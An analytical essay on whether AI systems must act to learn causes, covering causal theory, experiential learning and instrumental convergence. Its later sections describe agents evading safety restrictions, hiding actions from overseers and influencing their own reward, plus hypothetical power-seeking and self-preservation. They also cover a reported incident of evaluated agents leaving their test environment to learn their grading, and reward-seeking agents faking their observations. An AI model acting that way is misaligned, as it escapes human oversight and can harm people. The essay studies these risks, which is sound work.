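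The form of the noise can also reveal which variable is the cause. Let A be the roll of a die, and let B be A plus either 0 or 1, depending on a coin flip. The difference between B and A is independent of A but depends on B. When B is 7, the difference must be 1, but when B is 4, it may be 0 or 1. If a learner may assume that an effect is its cause plus independent noise, only "A causes B" fits. The same assumption does not help with the hospital records, because that example is perfectly symmetric.

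Emadi shows that a learner can work out nearly everything about the effects of interventions from observation alone if it already knows the causal graph (which variables directly affect which), the noise terms are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. If there are hidden common causes, the learner may be unable to work out some effects this way, even when it knows the graph. These conclusions depend on the assumptions being true, and an experiment is often the surest way to check a causal assumption.

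### Who has to run the experiment

The hierarchy theorem is about what kind of information a learner needs, regardless of who collected it. If a toxicologist gives a drug to randomly chosen volunteers and publishes the results, every reader gets evidence about do(A = 1). Pearl has argued that a machine-learning system that only fits observed data stays at the level of seeing, whatever it optimises. But *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". Scientific articles and programmers' accounts of debugging describe interventions, their outcomes and the reasons for them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists another source, recordings of robots labelled with the action taken at each step.

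A record of an action can be less informative than a record of an experiment. In the example of the resistant patients, every prescription was an action, but the survival rates were still misleading because the doctors' choices depended on something tied to survival. An agent has an advantage because it can choose its actions at random and know that it did. Readers of a good trial report can also know whether the choice was random, because the report describes how the researchers assigned the treatment.

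People learn better from experiments they choose themselves. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults four objects and a machine that switched on only for some of them. In the harder version, two particular objects had to be on the machine together to switch it on. One group chose their own tests. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. People in a third group proposed tests but were then shown the results of another person's tests. In the harder version, 69% of the first group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the second and 12% of the third.

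The first two groups had the same evidence, so the hierarchy theorem doesn't explain the gap between them. The watchers had enough information but made less use of it, perhaps because the tests didn't address the possibilities they had in mind. A machine that reads trial reports may or may not have this weakness. The third group's result may partly reflect confusion, since they received answers to questions they hadn't asked. A system that proposes experiments for people to run would be better placed, because it would see the results of the experiments it proposed, as the first group did.

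The more serious problem with relying on others is that they may not have run the right experiment, as with the drug company's new compound. Someone must eventually run it, but the theorems don't require that it be the AI.

### Passive training in how to experiment

Even the skill of experimenting can be learned from passive data. Lampinen and colleagues built an artificial world with five variables whose causal links changed between episodes. In each episode, an expert program first intervened on every variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to push a given variable as high as possible. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert without acting during training.

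In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The network then acted in worlds where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had worked best or relying on correlations. But it had to intervene during the test, since watching alone wasn't enough to find the new links.

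A second version had ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered in each episode. The network learned to experiment on those five and ignore the rest, even for combinations that had never appeared in the recordings.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to alter objects to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. Its instructions contained four worked examples, covering only two of the three properties. The model could solve new cases in which the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

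The environments were small and simple, and the recordings showed an expert experimenting well. Lampinen and colleagues expect that further training through action would usually produce more robust strategies. Still, their results are evidence against the claim that a system can learn to experiment only by experimenting. They also mean that developers can't prevent a system from learning how to intervene just by keeping it passive during training.

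Results from other researchers are mixed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier tests with a machine like the one in the adults' experiment. Networks trained by imitation handled causal structures from their training but failed on new ones. Networks trained by reinforcement learning failed in the same way, so acting during training did not guarantee success.

Newer language models do better, though unevenly. Samiei and colleagues let six models choose their own tests in the adults' task. In the harder version, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials (92%), compared with 34 of the 51 adults who chose their own tests (67%). DeepSeek's chat model succeeded in one of 24 trials. All six models could run any test, so the differences among the models came from how well they chose tests and reasoned about the results.

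Researchers disagree about how much causal knowledge language models get from text. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that they model correlations between words, and that their causal judgments shift with word order and irrelevant detail. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, thinks they learn causal structure by comparing huge numbers of texts that differ in a few respects, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. The parallel is imperfect because the training procedure, unlike an experimenter, doesn't control what varies. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which uses a language model to propose interventions, offers a simpler explanation. It says that scientific writers understand causes, so the patterns in their causal statements reflect real causal structure, and a model that learns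 those patterns benefits from the writers' knowledge.

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) seems to make a stronger case for action. Roy and Parbhoo prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuned or prompted models can't reliably separate causal graphs whose descriptions are nearly identical. One condition is that training barely changes the network's internal features, which may not hold for real models. Their remedy is to ask a fixed language model many small questions, such as whether setting one variable would change another. An ordinary program then uses the answers to update each graph's probability.

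But these "interventions" are only questions to a model and change nothing in the world. The method can organise information the model already contains or can derive, but it can't supply a missing experimental result. The evidence that it works on large graphs is also weak, because the correct answer to every question in that benchmark is no, so a program that always rejected the proposed cause would get a perfect score.

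### What competent agents must know

Two theorems from Google DeepMind connect knowledge and agency more directly. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that must keep making good decisions when its environment changes. The system is told what has changed but isn't retrained. They prove that if its decisions are close to optimal under a large enough range of changes, a researcher can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from those decisions alone. The closer the decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model.

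The proof uses points where the best decision changes. Suppose a system has to guess whether a patient has liver damage. A researcher tells it that, with probability *q*, someone gave this patient the drug, and that otherwise someone made sure the liver was healthy. If the drug causes damage with probability 0.8, the chance of damage is 0.8*q*, and the best guess changes from "healthy" to "damaged" once *q* passes 0.625. If the damage causes the prescription, giving the drug has no effect on the liver, so the chance is 0.5*q* and the system never has a reason to switch. Whether and when the system switches therefore shows which causal structure its guesses rely on.

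The second theorem is about systems that pursue goals over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that an agent can handle any goal made up of at most *n* steps, and that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A researcher can then work out, from its choices alone, the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

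$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Since the agent is competent, its choice shows which goal is easier to achieve, and many choices together narrow down the probability of an event. For an event with a probability of 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.06 if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

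Both theorems show that a system that does well across enough situations must contain a model of its environment. Neither proves that a system with such a model must pursue goals or must have acted to get it, so neither shows that knowledge requires agency. Both hold regardless of how developers trained the system.

The 2024 theorem covers decisions that have no effect on the environment, such as a classifier's choice of label, so it doesn't require an agent in the usual sense. A system that only makes predictions about livers would qualify. Richens and Everitt add that no system can learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. Learning one therefore still requires experimental data or assumptions, but it doesn't matter who ran the experiments.

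The 2025 theorem concerns goals, but it doesn't apply to every competent system. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that optimizes only for the immediate next step. Such an agent can do its job perfectly without a model of this kind. It might still have one, since the result only covers what we can learn from its choices.

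Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to calculate good decisions for any objective that depends on the modelled variables, without more data. A causal model learned entirely from other people's experiments would therefore be just as useful to an agent as one learned by acting. The model alone is not an agent, because someone still has to supply an objective and a program that searches for good decisions.

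### The causal objection to Scientist AI

Critics have used the hierarchy to argue that Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed system without goals, can't work. They say it is supposed to produce causal theories, but it learns conditional probabilities from a fixed dataset, and conditional probabilities belong to the level of seeing. Reinforcement learning lets a system find causes by acting, but Bengio wants to avoid this kind of training.

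The objection rests on a confusion between two kinds of conditional probability. The probability of liver damage given that a patient takes the drug belongs to the level of seeing. The probability that the drug causes liver damage, given everything in an archive that can include trials, is a judgment about a causal hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues designed the system to estimate the second kind of probability.

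If a system in the hospital example starts with equal confidence in the three causal structures and reads only the patient records, it should still give each a probability of one third. If it then reads about a trial in which 13 of 16 treated patients developed liver damage, the probability that the drug causes the damage rises to about 94%. The system could learn this without intervening only because the people who ran the trial had intervened.

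This depends on being able to tell a trial from an ordinary record, and a result from a claim about a result. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) plan to label the training data to make these distinctions. Direct measurements would be labelled as facts, and most other text as a record that someone made a certain claim. The system could then treat "this drug damages the liver" as a hypothesis and estimate its probability, even if a thousand web pages assert it. So far they have specified what the labelling must achieve, but not a complete method for doing it.

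A weaker version of the objection still holds. Where nobody has run the relevant experiment and no reliable assumption can replace it, the system can only report that it doesn't know, or suggest what people should test. Its ignorance could also be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harm from hidden goals, and exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the archive contains no trial of the compound, the system could work exactly as designed and still underestimate the risk to the first person who takes it.

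## The case for learning from one's own experience

Scientist AI would have to wait for people to run any experiment missing from its data. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to run experiments themselves. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from the results of their own actions.

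The argument starts from a shortage of data. Human writing contains only what people already know, and developers have used up most of the writing that could still improve a strong system. A program can generate more data, but if the program stays the same while the learner improves, the learner soon outgrows it. Experience doesn't have this limit, because a better learner reaches situations that a worse one never does. A strong chess player, for instance, learns from positions that don't come up in beginners' games.

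Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton make the defensible claim that imitation alone probably won't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, but they go too far when they write that agents trained on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses by studying the astronomer Tycho Brahe's measurements. A system that read everything toxicologists have published could likewise find a pattern that none of them had noticed.

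### How the new agents would differ

The language models that Silver and Sutton had in mind deal with short episodes, in which a user asks something, the model answers, and little carries over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years, so that it can pursue long-term goals and learn from results that take time to appear. A health agent could follow a user's sleep, exercise and diet through wearable sensors and change its advice as it found out what worked. Besides exchanging text with people, agents might operate a computer, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

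Silver and Sutton's most important proposal in the essay is to use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after an agent acts. Examples include exam results, heart rate, the strength of a material and the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Developers often train language models instead on the opinions of human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert can rate a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. An agent that learns only from the expert's ratings can't discover that a recipe is better than the expert thinks.

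Users would still set the goals. If a user asked to become fitter, a separate neural network might compute a reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent would learn from a large number of these measurements, and a small amount of feedback on the user's reported satisfaction would adjust the formula over time, determining which measurements counted.

Finally, Silver and Sutton expect agents to develop their own ways of reasoning. They doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they worry that a system that imitates human reasoning will copy its mistakes. A system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have relied on Newton's mechanics. People moved past these views by testing ideas against the world. An agent could do the same by building a model that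 predicts the effects of its actions and correcting the model whenever a prediction fails.

But this history, like the causal hierarchy theorem, shows only that someone has to run experiments, not that every reasoner has to run its own.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also argue that an agent should never stop learning. They explained this argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that was also talking to them about investment. They say the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't each hold a complete model of the other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. An approximation that works in one part of the world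 will fail in another, so the agent has to keep adjusting it.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) expresses the idea mathematically by placing the agent inside its environment, whose rules carry out the agent's computations. The agent takes up only part of the environment and always has less capacity than the environment does. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the world always seems to be changing to a learner this small.

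In the interview, Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a program, because any such program is tiny compared with the world and can only produce a small, inaccurate copy of it. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what the right data look like. An interviewer objects that some makers of self-driving cars train mostly in simulation. Javed replies that their engineers have to keep correcting the simulator whenever it doesn't match real roads. He thinks an agent should build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

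The hypothesis is plausible and gives developers a good reason to keep updating AI systems, but a weaker reason to make them agents. The atmosphere is also far too complex for any weather model to capture fully, yet developers can retrain the model every night on new measurements without letting it act.

The argument is most convincing for skills that depend on the learner's own body. Javed points out that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, so he has to find the right movements himself. By contrast, whether a compound damages the liver doesn't depend on the learner.

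### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply the computing power for what it calls "superlearners", according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026).

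*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to cofound Oak Lab with Javed. They want to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed admits that just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts with current technology, but he expects the goal to come within reach in five to ten years.

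The first technical problem is catastrophic forgetting. When a network adjusts all its parameters to fit one new example, it damages what it learned before. Developers of language models mostly avoid this by freezing the parameters before release, or by updating them on large batches of data from many users at once. Oak Lab plans to give every parameter its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that a new example substantially changes only a few parameters. It also plans to keep adding units with random connections, because a network gradually loses the random variety it started with and becomes worse at forming new concepts.

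Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" this way. For large systems, this is still a prediction, and Javed expects results to get worse before they get better. He thinks the big AI companies can't take this approach because they have products to maintain.

### The kittens in the carousel

Psychologists have long studied whether learners need to act. In a 1963 study, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around freely, and a linkage carried the other wherever the first went, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the sides apart.

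In a later experiment, Hein and colleagues let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kittens could guide their movements with the first eye but not with the second. General timidity or weakness is a poor explanation for this result, because it would have affected performance with both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the carousel result. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the riding kittens had simply paid less attention. In 1988 they tested kittens that couldn't walk around but had toy cars to watch. These kittens learned to judge depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to look at did not. Moving around may help kittens partly by giving them a reason to look.

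### The tandem experiment

Attention can't explain the results of a similar experiment with neural networks. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on 57 Atari video games. The two networks in each pair had the same design but started from different random settings. The active network played the game for 200 million steps, and both networks learned from the records of its play, training on the same batches of data in the same order. Apart from their starting settings, the networks differed only in that the active one had chosen the moves.

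The passive network usually did far worse when it played. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different moves as best in more than 75% of situations on average. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three possible moves and many mistakes do no lasting harm.

In a second version, the researchers trained one network until it played well and then made an exact copy. The original kept playing but stopped learning, and the copy went on learning from the original's games. In all except the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse, though it should at least have stayed as good as it was.

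This happens because the passive network can misjudge moves that the active network rarely makes. Each network estimates how many points every available move will eventually earn, and it normally picks the move with the highest estimate. Suppose in some position moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 2. The active network nearly always moves left, so the records contain thousands of examples of moving left and only a few of moving right. The passive network has to guess the value of moving right from other situations. If it guesses 11, it will move right every time it plays. An active network with the same wrong estimate would also move right, but it would earn 2 points and correct the estimate.

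Several other tests support this explanation. When the active network made more random moves, its records covered more of the alternatives, and the passive network came closer to matching it. Extra training on the same records made the passive network worse. The gap between the two shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive network's data came from its own games, and disappeared when half did.

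In a test that separates prediction from action, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a copied network only to predict the points that followed the moves in the records. Its predictions for those records became accurate, but it played terribly because it still overestimated some moves that the records rarely contained. This is much stronger evidence that an agent needs practice to act well than that a system needs practice to predict well. A predictor can still be wrong about unusual actions, which matters if people ask it what would happen if they tried one.

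Researchers have since found better ways to learn from recorded data, such as pessimistic training, which lowers the estimates for moves that the records rarely contain. In the example, this could bring the guess of 11 below 10, so the network would move left. In 2022, Aviral Kumar and colleagues used pessimistic training on recordings of 40 Atari games. The players in the recordings averaged about half of human performance, but the network reached nearly human level without playing during training. Lampinen and colleagues' network, which learned to experiment by imitating an expert, also succeeded without practice.

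These results are consistent with Ostrovski and colleagues' earlier conjecture that training on fixed data is unstable unless developers constrain it strongly, because pessimism is such a constraint. But a pessimistic system may never learn that a neglected move is the best one.

### Closed worlds and the open world

In the tandem experiment, the network that acted did so only inside a video game. Games are closed worlds, where programmers know all the rules and a computer can work out the result of every action. Proof checkers and programs running on an isolated computer are closed worlds too. How far an AI system can get without affecting anything outside the computer depends on how much it can learn in such worlds. In the open world, nobody knows all the rules, results can take years to arrive, and some mistakes are permanent.

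Silver and Sutton accept that this difference matters. They write that reinforcement learning had its early successes in simulators with one clearly defined reward, and that those systems never progressed to open-ended problems with many vague goals. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton says that games and mathematics are easier because the system doesn't have to discover how its moves work. When AlphaProof applies a step to a proof, the proof-checking language Lean determines exactly what follows.

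Sutton also says that no AI system has both learned a model of its world and planned with it, though he allows there may be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it learned how chess, Go and Atari games work without access to their rules and planned with what it learned. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system yet plans with abstract concepts it has discovered itself.

An AI system can also get far more experience in mathematics than in drug testing. AlphaProof generated about 100 million proofs. A laboratory robot that tested a compound on liver cells every minute would need about 190 years to run that many tests. A thousand robots could do it in ten weeks, but only for tests on cells, and no company could run 100 million trials on people.

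Many tasks fall between the two kinds. A program that sorts a list is easy to check on an isolated computer, but a program that sends messages to customers has effects that no test there will reveal. Some companies are trying to simulate more of the open world inside closed ones. The start-up Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces where agents can practise office jobs, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn* (Stanciuc, 2026). An agent can make mistakes there without harming a real customer. But the simulated customers are only as realistic as programmers or other models can make them, which is Sutton's complaint about synthetic data.

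### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is the best test so far of how much a system can achieve in a closed world. In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's medal, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures, and proof-checking programs confirmed several of the results.

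These successes support Silver and Sutton's claim that AI can go beyond human knowledge, since nobody knew the proofs before. They also count against the idea that a system has to act in the open world to make major discoveries, because proving a theorem doesn't require a robot, a laboratory or contact with the public.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to experience. The language models learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics before they practised on problems, and even AlphaProof started from human proofs. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiment, models that had learned more from human games also gained more from practice. The same may be true in mathematics, in which case the essay draws too sharp a contrast between an era of human data and an era of experience.

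These results are also limited as evidence about most sciences, because a mathematical proof follows from axioms that the system already has. In principle, the system can find the proof by computing for long enough. But if nobody has tested a new compound, computing for longer may never settle whether it damages the liver.

A proof checker also tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is important or whether a new definition will help mathematicians understand something. If a person mistranslates a question into formal language, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Rewards from a checker therefore teach a system to prove things, but people still have to supply much of the judgment about what to prove.

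Closed worlds are safer in one respect, because mistakes during training stay inside the computer. But the trained system is goal-directed to some degree, and a developer can later connect it to the internet or a laboratory.

### Would learning from experience make agents safer?

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their programme would increase some risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to understand. But Silver and Sutton also describe three ways learning from experience could make AI safer.

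First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt. After a pandemic or an equipment failure, a fixed system may keep doing something that no longer works, while a learning agent can notice the change. Silver and Sutton add that it could recognise when its behaviour worries or distresses people and change that behaviour.

This works only if the harm is visible. Suppose a health agent recommends a supplement that improves its user's sleep and energy while slowly damaging the liver. Early liver damage often causes no symptoms, so the user is pleased. The measurements that make up the agent's reward all improve, and it learns to recommend more of the supplement. Adaptability can also be a risk. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could learn to get around malfunctioning hardware, but an agent that is good at this may also try to get around safety restrictions.

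The second claim is that people can correct a bad reward as they go. Silver and Sutton discuss the thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. In their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when someone starts gaming them, and they admit that their scheme can't guarantee perfect alignment.

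Gradual correction is useful for a tutor that sets too much homework, because the student can complain and the tutor can adjust. It is much less useful when the first serious mistake is irreversible, or when the agent hides what it is doing because it expects people to object. The agent might also influence the feedback that sets its reward.

Silver and Sutton want to move beyond human judgment because it limits what agents can discover, but their proposal relies on it to catch bad rewards. Users who have seen the results of an action can judge it better than raters who haven't. But if an agent becomes superhuman, its users may not understand its actions well enough to object in time.

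The third claim is that the physical world will slow AI progress. Even if an AI designs a drug, the trials still take years. Silver and Sutton think such delays may naturally limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

Slow experiments do limit how fast an agent can learn about drugs, but they limit AI research the least, because much of it consists of writing code and running it on computers. An agent can do that work without waiting for a patient to recover or a material to wear out. Many copies of an agent can also gather experience at the same time, and Sutton expects people to copy trained agents instead of teaching each new one from the beginning. A system that relies on people to run its experiments also has to wait for slow trials.

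## Why the pursuit of knowledge can lead an agent to do harm

An agent that can run its own experiments doesn't have to wait for people, but it may run experiments that people would never allow. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical research and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the story as an example of a badly specified goal.

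The system in Russell's story seeks knowledge only to help cure cancer. Theorists have also described agents whose only goal is knowledge. Either kind may have a reason to harm people, and an agent with no such reason can still cause a disaster by trying things to see what happens.

### Knowledge as a means

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several "drives" that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers counteract them. The main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot that only plays chess. It would play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to break into other machines. It also has a reason to keep running, since it can't win games while it is off. Matter, energy and time are useful for almost any goal, and an agent that values only chess has no reason to care if it hurts others to get them.

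An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals are useful across such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples include survival, resources, better technology and greater intelligence, and he adds that agents will tend to value many kinds of information for the same reason.

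Decision theorists measure how useful a piece of information is by comparing the best decision an agent can make with it to the best decision it can make without it:

$$\mathrm{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, y]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a drug company should sell its new compound, and the agent's utility is the company's profit. With probability 0.7 the compound is safe and would earn $10 million. Otherwise it damages the liver and would cost the company $20 million. Selling it untested has an expected profit of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or $1 million. With a perfect test on volunteers, the agent would sell the compound only if it was safe, for an expected profit of $7 million. The test is therefore worth $6 million to the agent, which would ignore any injury to the volunteers that didn't reduce the company's profit.

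In this model information never has a negative value, because the agent can always disregard it, but it has no value if no possible result would change the decision. Bostrom also notes that learning takes time and effort, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. So the thesis doesn't predict that agents will be curious about everything. It also suggests that an agent has less to gain from running its own experiments if people answer its questions quickly and well.

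Even a modest goal can create an endless demand for information. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again in case it made a mistake. If each check halves the remaining chance of an unnoticed error, 20 checks reduce that chance about a millionfold, but no number of checks eliminates it. An agent with no other goal would keep checking, and would gather more resources to check with. If its developers included a small penalty for each check, it would eventually stop.

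### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad objects that an agent may find something useful without pursuing it, and may pursue it without going to extremes. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To predict a catastrophe, someone would have to show that agents will seek power even if doing so disempowers humanity. The agent in Russell's story goes to such extremes only because it gives almost no weight to the people it infects.

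Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would follow instructions so literally. As a test, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model listed sensible strategies, and when Thorstad suggested giving everyone tumours, it refused on moral grounds.

This is good evidence that the model could tell what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about how a model will act during a long task after reinforcement learning has rewarded it for success. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered another company's systems, mainly to learn how their assigned task was being graded, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

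Some researchers have tried to prove the thesis mathematically by counting possible goals. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back. One leads to a single outcome and the other to a choice of nine. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a 90% chance of taking the second door. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2021, and suggested that agents will therefore tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

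Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which developers add a third door that leads to 90 harmless outcomes, such as counting sheep in 90 different ways. By the same reasoning, 90% of agents should choose to count sheep. If that seems wrong, it is because an agent would probably value all 90 outcomes about equally, so the number of outcomes behind a door doesn't predict much. Thorstad adds that we learn little about an agent's actual goal by counting the goals it could have had. Developers don't pick goals at random, although they also can't yet choose them precisely.

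*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. It treats information and resources as ways of gaining power, and concludes that power is useful for most goals. But Tarsney also proves that no instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. If an agent can have either a laboratory or a library, we can't say which gives it more power until we know whether it wants to cure diseases or write history. The thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that power would let it bring about whatever outcome it preferred.

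An agent that wants to keep its options open may even have a reason not to disempower people. Thorstad cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity could close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

The case for instrumental convergence is therefore strongest for information that is useful and easy to get. A capable agent will usually acquire such information when it can. Whether it would hurt someone to do so depends on how much weight its goal gives to that harm and whether it is able to cause it.

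### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

If the trouble comes from a badly chosen goal, developers might do better to give an agent no goal except learning. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed such an agent, which needs no teacher or rewards and aims only to explore its world fully.

The agent starts with a list of every world a computer program could describe, and gives each one a weight. Whenever it observes something, it crosses out the worlds that are inconsistent with it. It picks its actions to minimize the total weight of the worlds left on the list at some distant time. It therefore looks for observations it considers improbable, because those eliminate the most weight.

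Seeking surprise is a good way for an agent to learn if the world is deterministic. Otherwise, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, noise distracts the agent from working out which possible world it is in. It would rather watch flips of a fair coin, which give it 1 bit of surprise each, than test a compound that it considers 10% likely to be toxic, because even a perfectly reliable test gives only about 0.47 bits on average. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, distinguishes this kind of noise from uncertainty about which world is real.

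In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) solved this by having the agent maximise its expected information gain, which is zero for pure noise. They prove that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

These agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run exactly. Developers use a rougher version, called a curiosity reward, to train networks on tasks where ordinary rewards are rare. In a maze with one prize, for example, a network that moves at random may never reach the prize, so it gets nothing to learn from. The developers therefore add a bonus for reaching situations that the network predicts badly:

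$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here *ŝ* is what the network predicted it would observe next, *s* is what it observed, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus fades for familiar places as the predictions improve, but it doesn't fade for unpredictable noise. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let an agent switch it to random channels, which made the agent much slower at finding the prize.

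### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau demonstrate one attractive property of pure knowledge-seekers using an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to change its own observations. Ring and Orseau consider how four ideal agents would use the box.

- *A reinforcement-learning agent* sets the box to show the highest possible reward at every step. If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5 out of 1, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
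- *A goal-seeking agent* judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal. If faking those observations is quicker than reaching the goal, it fakes them.
- *A prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It sets the box to show something simple, blocks out the real world and predicts perfectly from then on.
- *A knowledge-seeking agent* has no lasting use for the box. If it programs a toxicity meter to read "safe", it will see "safe" whether or not the compound is toxic, so the reading can't eliminate any hypothesis about the compound.

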